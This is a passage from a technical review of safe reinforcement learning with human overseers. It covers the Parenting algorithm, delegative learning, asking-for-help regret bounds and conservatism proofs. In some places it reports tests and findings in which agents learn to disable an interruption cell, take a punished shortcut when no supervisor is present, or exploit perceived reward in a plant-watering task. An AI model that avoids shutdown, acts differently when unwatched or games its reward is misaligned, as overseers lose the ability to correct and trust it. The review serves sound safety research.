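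Frye and Feige describe stored labels for a preference and for a tie, but none for a rejection. Answering "neither" therefore seems to prevent the harm without teaching the agent anything. The agent would learn to avoid the water only from a later pair in which one action was safe.

In the human phase of HIRL, a person watched every frame for hours. In Frye and Feige's method, the person only has to be available when the agent asks, but the agent must recognise when it is somewhere new. Counting is enough for this on a map with a handful of cell types. For richer surroundings, they suggest a neural network that estimates how novel a scene is, but they did not build one.

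Even on these maps, the count can leave out a cell that matters for safety. One of the maps contains a box that the agent can push, and pushing it into a corner is irreversible. Whether a push is safe depends on what lies behind the box, two cells from the agent, but the count covers only the four adjacent cells. An agent that had asked about several harmless pushes would treat a push into a corner as familiar.

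### How an answer changes the policy

When the agent does not ask for guidance, it sometimes records a clip of its behaviour. Some clips show the behaviour the agent currently rates best, and others begin with a different action. Occasionally the agent looks for two clips, one of each kind, that start in the same state, and asks the overseer which is better. It stores the answer with the answers to guidance queries, which count as clips one step long.

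Many systems would now infer a reward function from these answers and train the agent on that. Frye and Feige skip this step, partly because they consider reward models built from comparisons ambiguous. They treat the policy itself as a prediction of what the overseer prefers. If a and b are the first actions of two clips that start in state s, the predicted probability that the overseer prefers a is

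q = π(a|s) / (π(a|s) + π(b|s))

Training makes these predictions fit the stored answers by reducing the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ [μ log q + (1 − μ) log(1 − q)]

The sum runs over all stored answers. The label μ is 1 if the overseer preferred a, 0 if they preferred b, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is large when the policy gave a low probability to the answer the overseer chose.

Suppose that in the corner of the island the policy gives "down" a probability of 40% and each of the other three actions 20%. The overseer prefers "right" to "down". The policy gave this answer a probability of q = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3, so the loss is −log(1/3) ≈ 1.10. Gradient descent changes the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A moderate step would raise "right" to 25% and lower "down" to 34%, which brings q to 0.42 and the loss to 0.86. If the overseer instead judges the two actions equal,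 the loss is lowest when the policy gives them equal probability.

The agent updates its policy after every move and keeps reusing the answers it has already received, so a single answer can change the policy a lot. This is why so few answers are enough on a small map. The agent can also learn not to step into the water without doing so, if someone first compares that step with a better one.

### Deaths on the island

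Frye and Feige trained agents from scratch on the island map until the agents had learned the best policy. They did this 1,000 times with each of four methods and counted the deaths during training.

| Method | Deaths in training | Guidance queries | Clip comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 ± 700 | none | none |
| Direct policy learning alone | 47 ± 14 | none | 51 ± 13 |
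| Lax Parenting | 15 ± 7 | 25 ± 5 | 6 ± 5 |
| Conservative Parenting | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 49 ± 8 | 0 |

In both the second and fourth rows, the overseer gave about 50 judgements, but deaths fell from 47 to 0.6 when the agent asked for those judgements before acting. Since the number of judgements was about the same, nearly all of the improvement came from their timing. Lax Parenting needed the fewest judgements, about 31, but had 15 deaths.

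The simulated overseer in these experiments never approved a fatal step, so the remaining deaths must have happened on steps the agent took without asking. If deaths occurred at random, an average of 0.6 per run would mean that about 45% of training runs included at least one, which would be a poor record if the deaths were catastrophes. Setting p to 1 would remove these deaths, but the agent would then ask before every step forever.

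### Interruptions, absent supervisors and unfamiliar rooms

In most of the other tests, the agents had already learned to navigate mazes by ordinary reinforcement learning. They kept practising mazes while the overseer trained them so they would not forget how. This is the same remedy for catastrophic forgetting that Xu and colleagues applied to memories of danger.

In one test, Frye and Feige examined whether an agent would learn to avoid interruption. The map contains a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the attempt, which represents a person switching it off, and a button that disables this cell. An agent rewarded for speed learns to press the button. After 50 queries to an overseer who never preferred avoiding interruption, the agent's favoured route did not include the button in any of 100 trials.

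Another test checked whether an agent would behave well only under supervision. A shortcut leads through a yellow cell, and the agent is punished for stepping on it only when a supervisor is present, as shown by red bars at the sides of the map. An ordinary learner discovers that it earns more reward by taking the shortcut when the bars are missing. In Parenting, unsupervised actions produce no feedback, so the agent cannot discover this reward. It still faces a distribution shift, because the map looks different without the bars. Frye and Feige trained agents for 50 queries with the bars in place and then removed them. In 100 trials, no agent took the shortcut, but in four the agent ran into a wall. The researchers had also changed a setting for this test so that the network relied less on the four neighbouring cells.

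Frye and Feige used the box map to test whether lessons carry over to new places. They generated 50 random maps that required moving the box and that a maze-trained agent could not yet solve, and set ten aside. Agents that an overseer had already trained on 20 of the other maps needed fewer queries to master these ten, and agents trained on 40 needed fewer still. Frye and Feige imagine a manufacturer that trains household robots in many simulated and real homes, so that customers would only have to add a little training.

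Today's agents would bring far more prior knowledge to these maps. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the maps to four language models from 2025, with no training and no description of the goal. All four did nearly as well as possible on the island. Agents that start with general knowledge evidently don't need thousands of deaths to learn about water, so Parenting's most dramatic result matters less for them.

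The other problems remained. All four models took the punished shortcut, whether or not the supervisor was there. On a map where the agent has to water plants, GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 based on what it perceived but only 3.4 by the true measure, which is consistent with it exploiting a flaw in what it perceives. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened. Human judgement would still add something in these situations.

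Çağatan and Zhao also found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored highly for not resisting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. Parenting's perfect record on the interruption test also calls for caution, because it shows only that the agents never chose to press the button. An agent that had just learned which route the overseer liked would pass too.

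### How longer clips take the agent past the overseer

Direct policy learning alone is short-sighted, because the agent repeats the overseer's judgement of single steps. Some safety researchers want agents to be short-sighted, but this limits what the agent can achieve. Maturation loosens that limit, because a person who may not recognise a brilliant move by itself will probably prefer it if they also see the benefits that follow.

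Frye and Feige demonstrated this on the plant-watering map. The agent waters a dry plant by stepping onto its cell, and each watered plant has a 5% chance of drying out again at each step. Stepping into a bucket on the map makes the whole garden look watered, but the simulated overseer never preferred that. The overseer's own policy was to walk clockwise around the edge of the garden, which watered about two plants in a ten-step episode.

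The overseer judged each clip by the score

r₀ + … + r_{T−1} + V_p(s_T)

where T is the length of the clip and each r is 1 if the agent watered a dry plant on that step and 0 otherwise. V_p(s_T) is the value of the clip's last state to the overseer, meaning the number of plants the overseer would expect to water from there by walking clockwise.

Training starts with clips of a single step. Suppose the plant behind the agent is dry and the next plant clockwise is not. A clockwise step waters nothing and leads to a state from which the overseer expects 1.5 waterings, for a score of 1.5. A step back waters one plant and leads to a state from which the overseer expects 1.3 more, for a score of 2.3. The overseer therefore prefers the step back, although it would never walk that way itself. The agent learns a policy, π₁, from such comparisons.

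When π₁ stops improving, the agent copies it to start a new policy, π₂, and presents two-step clips in which π₂ chooses the first action and π₁ chooses the second. The answers train only π₂, and only on the first action. In the next stage, π₃ chooses the first action, π₂ the second and π₁ the third, and so on.

Frye and Feige use a chess example to explain why the older policies finish the clip. In it, the overseer can see only one move ahead. If π₂ also chose the second move, it might pick one that prepares a checkmate that comes only after the clip ends. The overseer would not see its point and might mark the whole clip down. π₁ makes the second move instead. It has learned to make moves whose value this overseer recognises, so the clip ends in a position that the overseer can judge.

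The overseer made 1,000 comparisons at each clip length from one to four. By the end, the agent performed almost as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which watered more than five plants per episode. (The researchers had removed the bucket for that second agent, because it would otherwise have learned to use it.) The parented agent more than doubled the overseer's own performance, but training it took 4,000 comparisons in total. At five seconds each, a person would need about five and a half hours to train an agent to water 13 plants.

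### Why maturation works, at least on paper

Frye and Feige prove that, under certain conditions, maturation is a form of value iteration. This is a standard method for computing the best possible policy. It starts with a rough estimate of how good each state is and improves the estimate by looking one step further ahead in every round:

V_T(s₀) = max [r₀ + V_{T−1}(s₁)]

The maximum is over the actions available in s₀, and s₁ is the state to which the action leads.

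In maturation, the rough estimate is the overseer's V_p. With one-step clips, the overseer prefers whichever action gives the highest r₀ + V_p(s₁), so π₁ learns to choose that action. The value it achieves is V₁, the result of the first round of value iteration. With two-step clips, the score is r₀ + r₁ + V_p(s₂). Because π₁ chooses the second action, r₁ + V_p(s₂) equals V₁(s₁), so the score is r₀ + V₁(s₁). π₂ completes the second round by choosing the first action that maximizes this score. The same argument applies at every later stage, and value iteration converges to the optimal policy.

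The overseer only has to recognise which of two clips turned out better, and doesn't need to understand the agent's strategy. The proof requires them to judge this without error. It also requires each policy to converge in all relevant situations before the next stage begins, because later policies build on earlier ones. If π₁ has learned a bad final step, every longer clip will end with it. Frye and Feige also assume, for clarity, that each action has a single predictable result.

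An overseer can easily recognise the better outcome when both clips show how many plants the agent watered, but this is much harder if a clip contains damage that the overseer can't see or doesn't know to be damage. In that case, longer clips would help the agent optimise for outcomes that only look better.

The proof also doesn't establish how long the clips must become. Each round of value iteration is only guaranteed to shrink the largest error in the estimate by the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the garden, so four rounds are guaranteed to remove only about a third of the error. The garden agent did much better than that, presumably because four steps of foresight help a lot in a ten-step episode. In a task with a discount factor of 0.99, it could take 69 rounds to halve the error, and each clip would then be 69 steps long. Frye and Feige note that lengthening clips one step at a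 time may not suit other settings.

### What a longer clip costs

Real overseers will misjudge how things are going to turn out after a clip ends. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyse this problem for a newer algorithm that also trains a policy on clip comparisons without a reward model. They don't cite Parenting, but their judge works in much the same way, by adding the reward within the clip to an estimate of what will follow. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good a policy is will be no larger than

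(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν

Here L is the length of a clip, N is the total number of steps the judge watches, γ is the discount factor, and ν is the largest error in the judge's estimate of the future. The term with ν shrinks as clips get longer, because the judge sees more of what matters. With γ = 0.9, the judge's error counts in full for a one-step clip and at only about 14% for a 20-step clip. But the square-root term grows with clip length, because the same watching time yields fewer clips to learn from. When Assmus and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with the amount of material the judge could watch.

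This supports the basic idea of maturation for overseers who are imperfect but not hopeless. It also suggests long clips are worthwhile only if a lot of human time is available. Assmus and colleagues say their method needs many comparisons throughout training, which restricts it to tasks where feedback is easy to get.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) takes a different approach to performing well on long tasks. It replaces the advantage of each action in a clip with the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to that action, so ordinary supervised learning on comparisons is enough. For one-step clips from the same state, this gives essentially the same loss as Parenting, but for longer clips it uses every action, not just the first. It does not need maturation because it assumes that people's preferences already reflect how each action compares with the best possible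 one. This is a strong assumption about an overseer whom the agent is supposed to outperform, since, as Assmus and colleagues point out, a person may not know what the optimal policy is.

### A program in place of a parent

No human took part in the Parenting experiments. The program that stood in for the parent had access to the reward function and calculated the exact value of every state under its own safe policy. Its answers were consistent, did not get worse over time, and took every danger into account. The interruption and shortcut tests therefore show that an agent can learn a program's preferences from 50 answers and keep following them, but not that people's answers would contain the right preferences. The maps were also tiny, with four possible actions in each state.

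Frye and Feige acknowledge that experiments with real people in more complicated environments are needed. *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety* (2019), a post on the website of Faculty, the company where they worked, describes plans to study how the algorithm scales and whether it uses human input efficiently enough to be practical. No such study appears to have been published, and nobody seems to have tested the complete algorithm with a human overseer or in a larger environment, although many later systems use individual parts of it.

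There is some evidence on whether people judge clips as the program did. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who watched a delivery van drive around a grid. The van earned money for reaching its destination and lost money for hitting a sheep. The participants' choices depended on where the van started and ended in each clip, as well as on what it earned. A model that included these positions predicted the choices better than one that only added up the rewards.

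That partly supports the program's practice of valuing the end of a clip. But Knox and colleagues measured value by what an optimal driver could still achieve, while the program used its own imperfect policy as the baseline. The researchers also made sure that their participants were unusually well informed about the hazards. Participants learned the costs of everything on the map, practised driving, and took a test, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who did badly or preferred hitting a sheep.

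When people do consider what happens after the clip, their beliefs affect their choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge of the map connects to the right edge may prefer a clip in which the robot moves left, into a dead end. The paper proposes separating what a person wants from what they believe by learning both a reward function and the person's estimate of the future. Parenting trains the policy directly on the person's choice, so with short clips the agent would learn to walk into the dead end. A longer clip might correct this by showing the robot stuck at the edge.

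The closest later experiment on the same maps, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), replaces comparisons with warnings. A language model plans its moves, learns afterwards which steps were dangerous, and writes rules for itself in plain English. After three rounds of three attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically triggered no warnings on any of five maps, and Gemini 3 Flash triggered none on four. This takes far fewer attempts than training a network from scratch, and a person can read the resulting rules. But the warning comes after the step, so unlike a guidance query, it cannot prevent the first accident.

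The overseer was again a program with access to the true measure of safety, but Gallego made it less reliable by adding false alarms. When half of all harmless steps set off a warning, safety performance fell by only 15% on average, although it fell by 59% on the map with the absent supervisor. Every dangerous step still set off a warning, so these tests don't cover an overseer who misses hazards.

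## What can be proved when the overseer knows the dangers?

Frye and Feige counted deaths on a handful of small maps, whereas a proof covers every environment that meets its conditions. Proofs about fatal mistakes are rare because most reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error. A few researchers have dropped that assumption and instead given the agent an overseer it can ask.

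### Two worlds with the actions swapped

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a very small environment in which trial and error is hopeless. The agent starts in state s₁. Each time it takes action a, it stays there and receives a reward of 1. If it ever takes action b, it moves to state s₂ and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped.

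Before its first move, the agent can't tell which environment it is in. An agent that starts with action a does perfectly in the first and ruins itself in the second. An agent that tosses a coin ruins itself half the time in each. Cleverer exploration doesn't help, because the agent can only tell the environments apart by trying an action, and either action may be fatal.

State s₂ is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the long-term value it has lost. Successful learning is usually measured by regret, the gap between the agent's performance and that of a reference policy, which for Kosoy is the best possible policy. Theorists normally require total regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. For example, an agent that loses one point per step for 100 steps and then acts perfectly has an average loss of 0.1 after a thousand steps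 and 0.0001 after a million. An agent in the trap cannot meet this requirement, because it loses a point at every step forever and its average loss never falls.

Most theory avoids this problem by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and returning the agent to the start after each one. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for the second case eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is harmless in an Atari game but not in surgery or in controlling a spaceship, unless the agent can learn in a simulation that reproduces everything that matters about the real task.

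The agent therefore needs outside knowledge. For any task people can already do, somebody has this knowledge, and Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand individual decisions to such a person.

### Delegating to someone who never enters a trap

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either acts by itself at each step or delegates the step to the overseer, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. After delegating, it observes which action the overseer took and what happened. The proof requires two things of the overseer:

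- In every state, the overseer never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- In every state, the overseer takes an optimal action with a probability greater than ε, a fixed positive number that can be small.

The first condition allows no exceptions, but the second is easy to meet. With ε = 0.01, the overseer could be mediocre 98% of the time.

The agent begins with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each one pairs a description of how the environment works with a description of how the overseer behaves in it, and in every pair the overseer satisfies both conditions. The agent then proceeds as follows:

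1. It draws a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. It keeps this policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still in play. If the overseer would never take this action here according to even one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates the probabilities from what it observed, including the overseer's choices, and strikes out any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

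Suppose the only hypotheses are the two swapped environments, and the agent draws the first, in which a is safe. In the second, a leads to the trap, so the overseer would never take it there. The agent has not yet ruled out the second hypothesis, so it delegates, and the overseer takes a. This one delegation rules out the second hypothesis, which the agent could not have done safely by experiment. From then on, the agent can take a by itself.

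Delegations stay rare because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the overseer might do, so the overseer's choice tends to be evidence against some of them. Kosoy shows that the expected information from each delegation is at least of order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks instead of delegating forever over a remote possibility, but it also creates a small chance, at most about ηN, that the agent discards the true hypothesis.

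With well-chosen settings, the result is

regret ≤ C Ξ (1 − γ)^(1/4)

number of delegations: of the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4)

Here γ is the discount factor, so the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter to it. Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1. C is a fixed constant, and Ξ measures the difficulty of the problem, which grows with the number of hypotheses and actions, the loss from non-fatal errors, and 1/ε. As the horizon grows, the agent comes closer to the best possible performance and delegates a smaller share of its steps. If the horizon grows from ten thousand steps to a hundred million, the last factor in the regret falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the corresponding factor for delegations rises only from 10 to 100.

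Kosoy's agent can end up performing far better than its overseer, because it uses the overseer to learn which actions are safe and works out for itself which are best. In an environment where every action is safe, for example, an overseer who picked actions at random would satisfy both conditions, and an agent that always delegated would do just as badly.

The bound is very weak in practice. Ξ is larger than N^1.5, which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. If C is about 1, the bound then guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds 10¹² steps, which would take a laundry robot executing fifty commands a second more than 600 years. The proof shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it covers only environments with finitely many states.

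### Survival as a product of probabilities

A home robot will probably never see exactly the same scene twice, so it can't learn separately whether each state is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of hypotheses with a notion of similarity.

At each step t, the agent observes an input x_t, which describes its situation. It chooses an action or asks the overseer, whom they call the mentor. The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

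μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

and the agent's regret is

R_T = (product for the overseer) − (product for the agent)

If the overseer would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent survives with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want this total to approach zero as T grows. Requiring only the average regret per step to approach zero would be too lenient, because one fatal accident in a million steps adds very little to the average.

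The agent never observes the payoffs. In reality, people can see whether an action killed someone, but not that it had a 0.3% chance of doing so. The agent learns about danger only by watching what the overseer chooses.

For this to work, answers have to carry over from one situation to another. The assumption of local generalisation states that

|μ_t(x, π_m(x)) − μ_t(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

where π_m(x) is the action the overseer would take in x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations, and L is a constant. The left side is what the agent stands to lose, or gain, by using the overseer's answer for x′ when it is really in x. If two shirts are nearly alike, the iron setting that the overseer chose for one is nearly as safe for the other.

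### Why similarity is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, an agent that asks about only a vanishing share of its steps has regret approaching 1 in the worst case. This means the agent is almost certain not to survive, although the overseer is certain to.

The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section does not help predict which is safe in the next. The danger of the wrong action is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so local generalisation holds. The agent never asks a question in most sections, so it can only guess in those.

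Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, so the agent chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the probability of surviving them all is about e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The agent fails because the pattern of right answers is too irregular to learn from so few questions, and the small risks of its wrong choices accumulate.

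The way out is to assume that the overseer's policy is regular. Plaut and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. They give two versions of this condition:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are not too concentrated on particular situations. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers.
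- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity. An adversary may then choose the inputs freely.

A policy such as "iron only below a certain temperature", with the temperature unknown, belongs to a class with a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in the class permits a higher temperature while forbidding a lower one.

For the case of two actions, the algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class. At every step it does the following:

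1. With a small fixed probability it asks the overseer in any case, and reduces the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
2. If it didn't ask, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action this policy proposes.
3. It searches its record of answers for the most similar situation in which the overseer chose that same action. If nothing in the record is close enough, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

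The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes. The similarity check limits how bad each mistake can be, because the agent takes an action on its own only if the overseer chose that action in a nearby situation. The Blocker in Road Runner had no such check, and it let the agent run to a corner unlike anything in its training data.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero. The speed depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from other factors. For a million steps these expressions come to:

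| Dimensions n | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 530,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

The full bounds also contain a factor of log T, which is about 14 for a million steps. If the remaining constants are near 1, even the one-dimensional agent could therefore ask at every step without violating the bound. Like Kosoy's result, this one is an achievement because it shows that the numbers improve at all.

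### Getting work done in a world with traps

An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe could succeed by standing still, if standing still were safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the second paper from the Berkeley group, studies an agent that must also earn reward, in environments where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent.

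Regret now compares two runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the overseer. If the overseer would have reached a good state and stayed there forever, but the agent falls into a trap, the agent's regret grows with every step. Many other studies use more lenient definitions, under which an agent already in the trap would count as successful because nobody could do better from there.

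The 2025 paper needs no new algorithm for this step. Its central theorem states that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe, in the sense of the product of payoffs or a closely related sum, also earns nearly as much as the overseer:

regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) × regret in avoiding catastrophe

The proof splits the lost reward into two parts: the loss from reaching worse states than the overseer would, and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. Since the agent never observes payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof therefore applies the guarantee to payoff functions that encode the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which shows that the agent is about as likely as the overseer to end up in any given set of states. The catastrophe regret shrinks to zero as T grows, so the average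 loss of reward per step does too.

Plaut and colleagues describe this as the first guarantee of its kind for irreversible environments with infinitely many states. The number of questions also grows a little more slowly than before. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the main term falls from about 720,000 to 530,000. However, this agent ignores reward and learns only from the overseer's choices. The theorem therefore guarantees only that it will come close to the overseer, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy.

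The result still assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which real systems cannot yet do. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment and knows a class of policies that includes the overseer's.

### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, require less of the overseer. They note that an overseer may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never perform it themselves. For example, someone who cleans floors only with soap will never mix bleach with ammonia, whether or not they know that the mixture produces toxic gas.

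The agent assigns a probability to each world-model in a very large, possibly infinite collection. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. To decide whether to defer to the overseer, it draws one world-model and one model of the overseer at random and calculates the value the overseer would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

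Suppose nobody in the house has ever mixed two cleaning products. The agent's collection includes the true model of the world and a spoiled copy that matches it until somebody mixes two products, after which all rewards are zero forever. Both models fit every observation so far equally well. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the spoiled copy in its set. Any plan that involves mixing then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or lets the overseer decide.

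This works for any event that is computationally simple enough for the collection to contain such a copy. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever causes a given event before the overseer has done so is at most

(1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent gave to the spoiled copy at the outset. If w is one in a billion and the designers will accept a 1% risk, they have to set 1 − β to 10⁻¹¹. The agent also becomes at least as good as the overseer in the long run, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

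The drawback is that the agent treats harmless novelties the same way, since a spoiled copy exists for opening a new cupboard just as it does for mixing chemicals. The safety bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the results on matching the overseer and deferring less and less often hold only in the limit, and they do not include an estimate of how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter also say that the agent is intractable unless its collection of models is very simple.

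Still, this does relax the assumption that the overseer knows the hazards. An overseer's habits can keep an agent away from dangers the overseer could not name, but not when the agent's job is to do things the overseer has never done.

### What happens to the guarantees when the overseer is wrong

Since the agent in the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell is measured against the overseer, the overseer's own safety limits what the theorem is worth. Suppose the overseer avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step. The probability of surviving 1,000 steps is

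0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If the overseer avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.999 at each step, an agent with zero regret matches the overseer and causes a catastrophe within 1,000 steps with a probability of 63%. To survive 1,000 steps with a probability of 99%, the overseer would need to avoid catastrophe with a probability of about 0.99999 at each step. Over 10,000 steps, the original overseer survives with a probability of only about 0.00005, so even an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe has almost no regret.

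Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bound depends on the quality of the overseer. They argue that high-stakes applications should have an overseer who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This advice is sensible, but people can follow it only if they can tell how safe the overseer is, and they can't distinguish an overseer with an unrecognised blind spot from a safe one until an accident happens.

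The assumption of local generalisation does not expose the blind spot either. An overseer who pours bleach into every bucket, whatever is already in it, satisfies the assumption perfectly, because using the answer from one bucket for another makes no difference. Such a simple policy is also very easy to learn, so all the conditions of the theorem are met and the agent learns to pour bleach into every bucket.

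Kosoy's theorem fails in a different way, because an overseer who unknowingly enters traps violates its first condition. The algorithm treats an action as safe if the overseer might take it under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out. Suppose that running a certain dryer with nobody at home has a 1 in 2,000 chance of burning the house down, and that the overseer, who doesn't know this, does it once a week. In every hypothesis the agent considers, the overseer avoids traps, so the first time it sees the overseer go out with the dryer running, it rules out every hypothesis in which doing so is dangerous. The agent then treats the action as safe and, if running the dryer earns reward, may do it every day. This would raise the chance of a fire over a year from about 3% to 17%.

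Cohen and Hutter's guarantee stops applying at the same moment, because it covers only events that have never happened. They also show that their agent can choose actions at different rates from the overseer even when it takes only actions that the overseer takes. In their example, the overseer tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which yields twice as much reward as the other. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses the higher-reward action more than half the time in the long run. That is welcome if the actions differ only in reward, but with the dryer it would be another way for the agent to take a precedented risk more often than the overseer did.

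### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

Several results since 2025 allow for overseers who are imperfect, numerous or absent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that returns control to its several overseers when optimising looks risky. Its regret relative to the best overseer grows more slowly than time. It also has a guarantee much like Cohen and Hutter's, that the agent's own optimising policy does not trigger any given simple event until one of the overseers has. A larger group helps performance, because the agent is measured against the best member, but safety depends most on the least careful member, because the guarantee for an event ends once any overseer triggers it. The paper leaves computable versions to future work.

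Adding sources of feedback does not help if they all have the same blind spot. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves this for preference comparisons with an example in which one of two options is slightly better. People with perfect judgement would choose the better option over a reference with probability ½ + Δ, and the other option over the reference with probability ½. But every source answers at random, so the agent cannot learn which option is better and chooses wrongly half the time. Over K rounds it loses KΔ/2 on average, which is 50 for 1,000 rounds and Δ = 0.1, whether it consults one source or a hundred. The paper also shows that if ω is the total gap between actual and ideal feedback, regret of about order ω is unavoidable in the worst case.

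Feedback that is wrong in a consistent way can be worse than none. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports simulations in which an agent learned from an expert's data. At worst, an expert who erred by choosing among the wrong actions at random gave no benefit. When the data came mostly from actions that would be optimal in a different world, the agent did worse than one with no expert, because it concluded that it was in that other world. The paper calls this expert adversarial, but an honest person with a firm misconception would produce similar data.

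If the errors are small enough, designers can compensate for them. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), several overseers score each proposed action and a reference action, and the agent pays a penalty based on the differences. If the errors in the scores add up to at most σ, the penalty is off by at most 2σ. A penalty weight of

B/(κ* − 2σ)

is then enough for safety, where B is a constant and κ* is the smallest penalty that error-free scores would give to any harmful action. With κ* = 1, total errors of 0.2 raise the necessary weight by two thirds, and errors of 0.45 raise it tenfold. At 0.5 the formula breaks down. An overseer who misses a hazard completely gives the harmful action and the reference action the same score. If all of them miss it, the penalty is zero, and multiplying zero by a larger weight changes nothing.

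An overseer may also have a limited view but draw the right conclusions from it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a corrigible agent, which accepts correction and shutdown, benefits people on balance if switching it off does no harm on average and the overseer satisfies a condition called Vigilance. Vigilance requires the overseer to switch the agent off whenever, given what they have observed, continuing is worse in expectation than stopping. The proof therefore covers an overseer who can't observe everything, but not one who reads the labels on two chemicals and doesn't know what the mixture does.

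Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent with no overseer in *Learning When Not to Learn*. The agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and at each step it either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent tries the policy only in situations familiar enough to limit the possible loss, and stops using it where the evidence already shows harm. If the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's regret grows more slowly than time.

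Liaw and Plaut also prove that no agent can guarantee such regret if every situation is far from familiar, because any experiment may be ruinous and abstaining teaches the agent nothing about what it missed. The approach also requires someone to know in advance that the original policy is good in familiar situations and that doing nothing is safe, which is not true for a robot pressing a hot iron onto a shirt.

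## How does this compare with reward modelling from human feedback?

Most of the agents in these proofs learn directly from what an overseer chooses. In the best-known way of training AI systems on human judgement, developers first use people's judgements to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a piece of behaviour. The agent then learns by trial and error to score well on that function. Frye and Feige considered this approach when they designed Parenting but rejected it. They gave two reasons, both partly right: comparisons between behaviours leave the reward ambiguous, which can make a destructive route look better than a safe one, and the agent still has to try dangerous actions while it learns.

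### From comparisons to a reward

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years, but only on fairly simple tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work with deep neural networks. Their system ran three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to earn more predicted reward.
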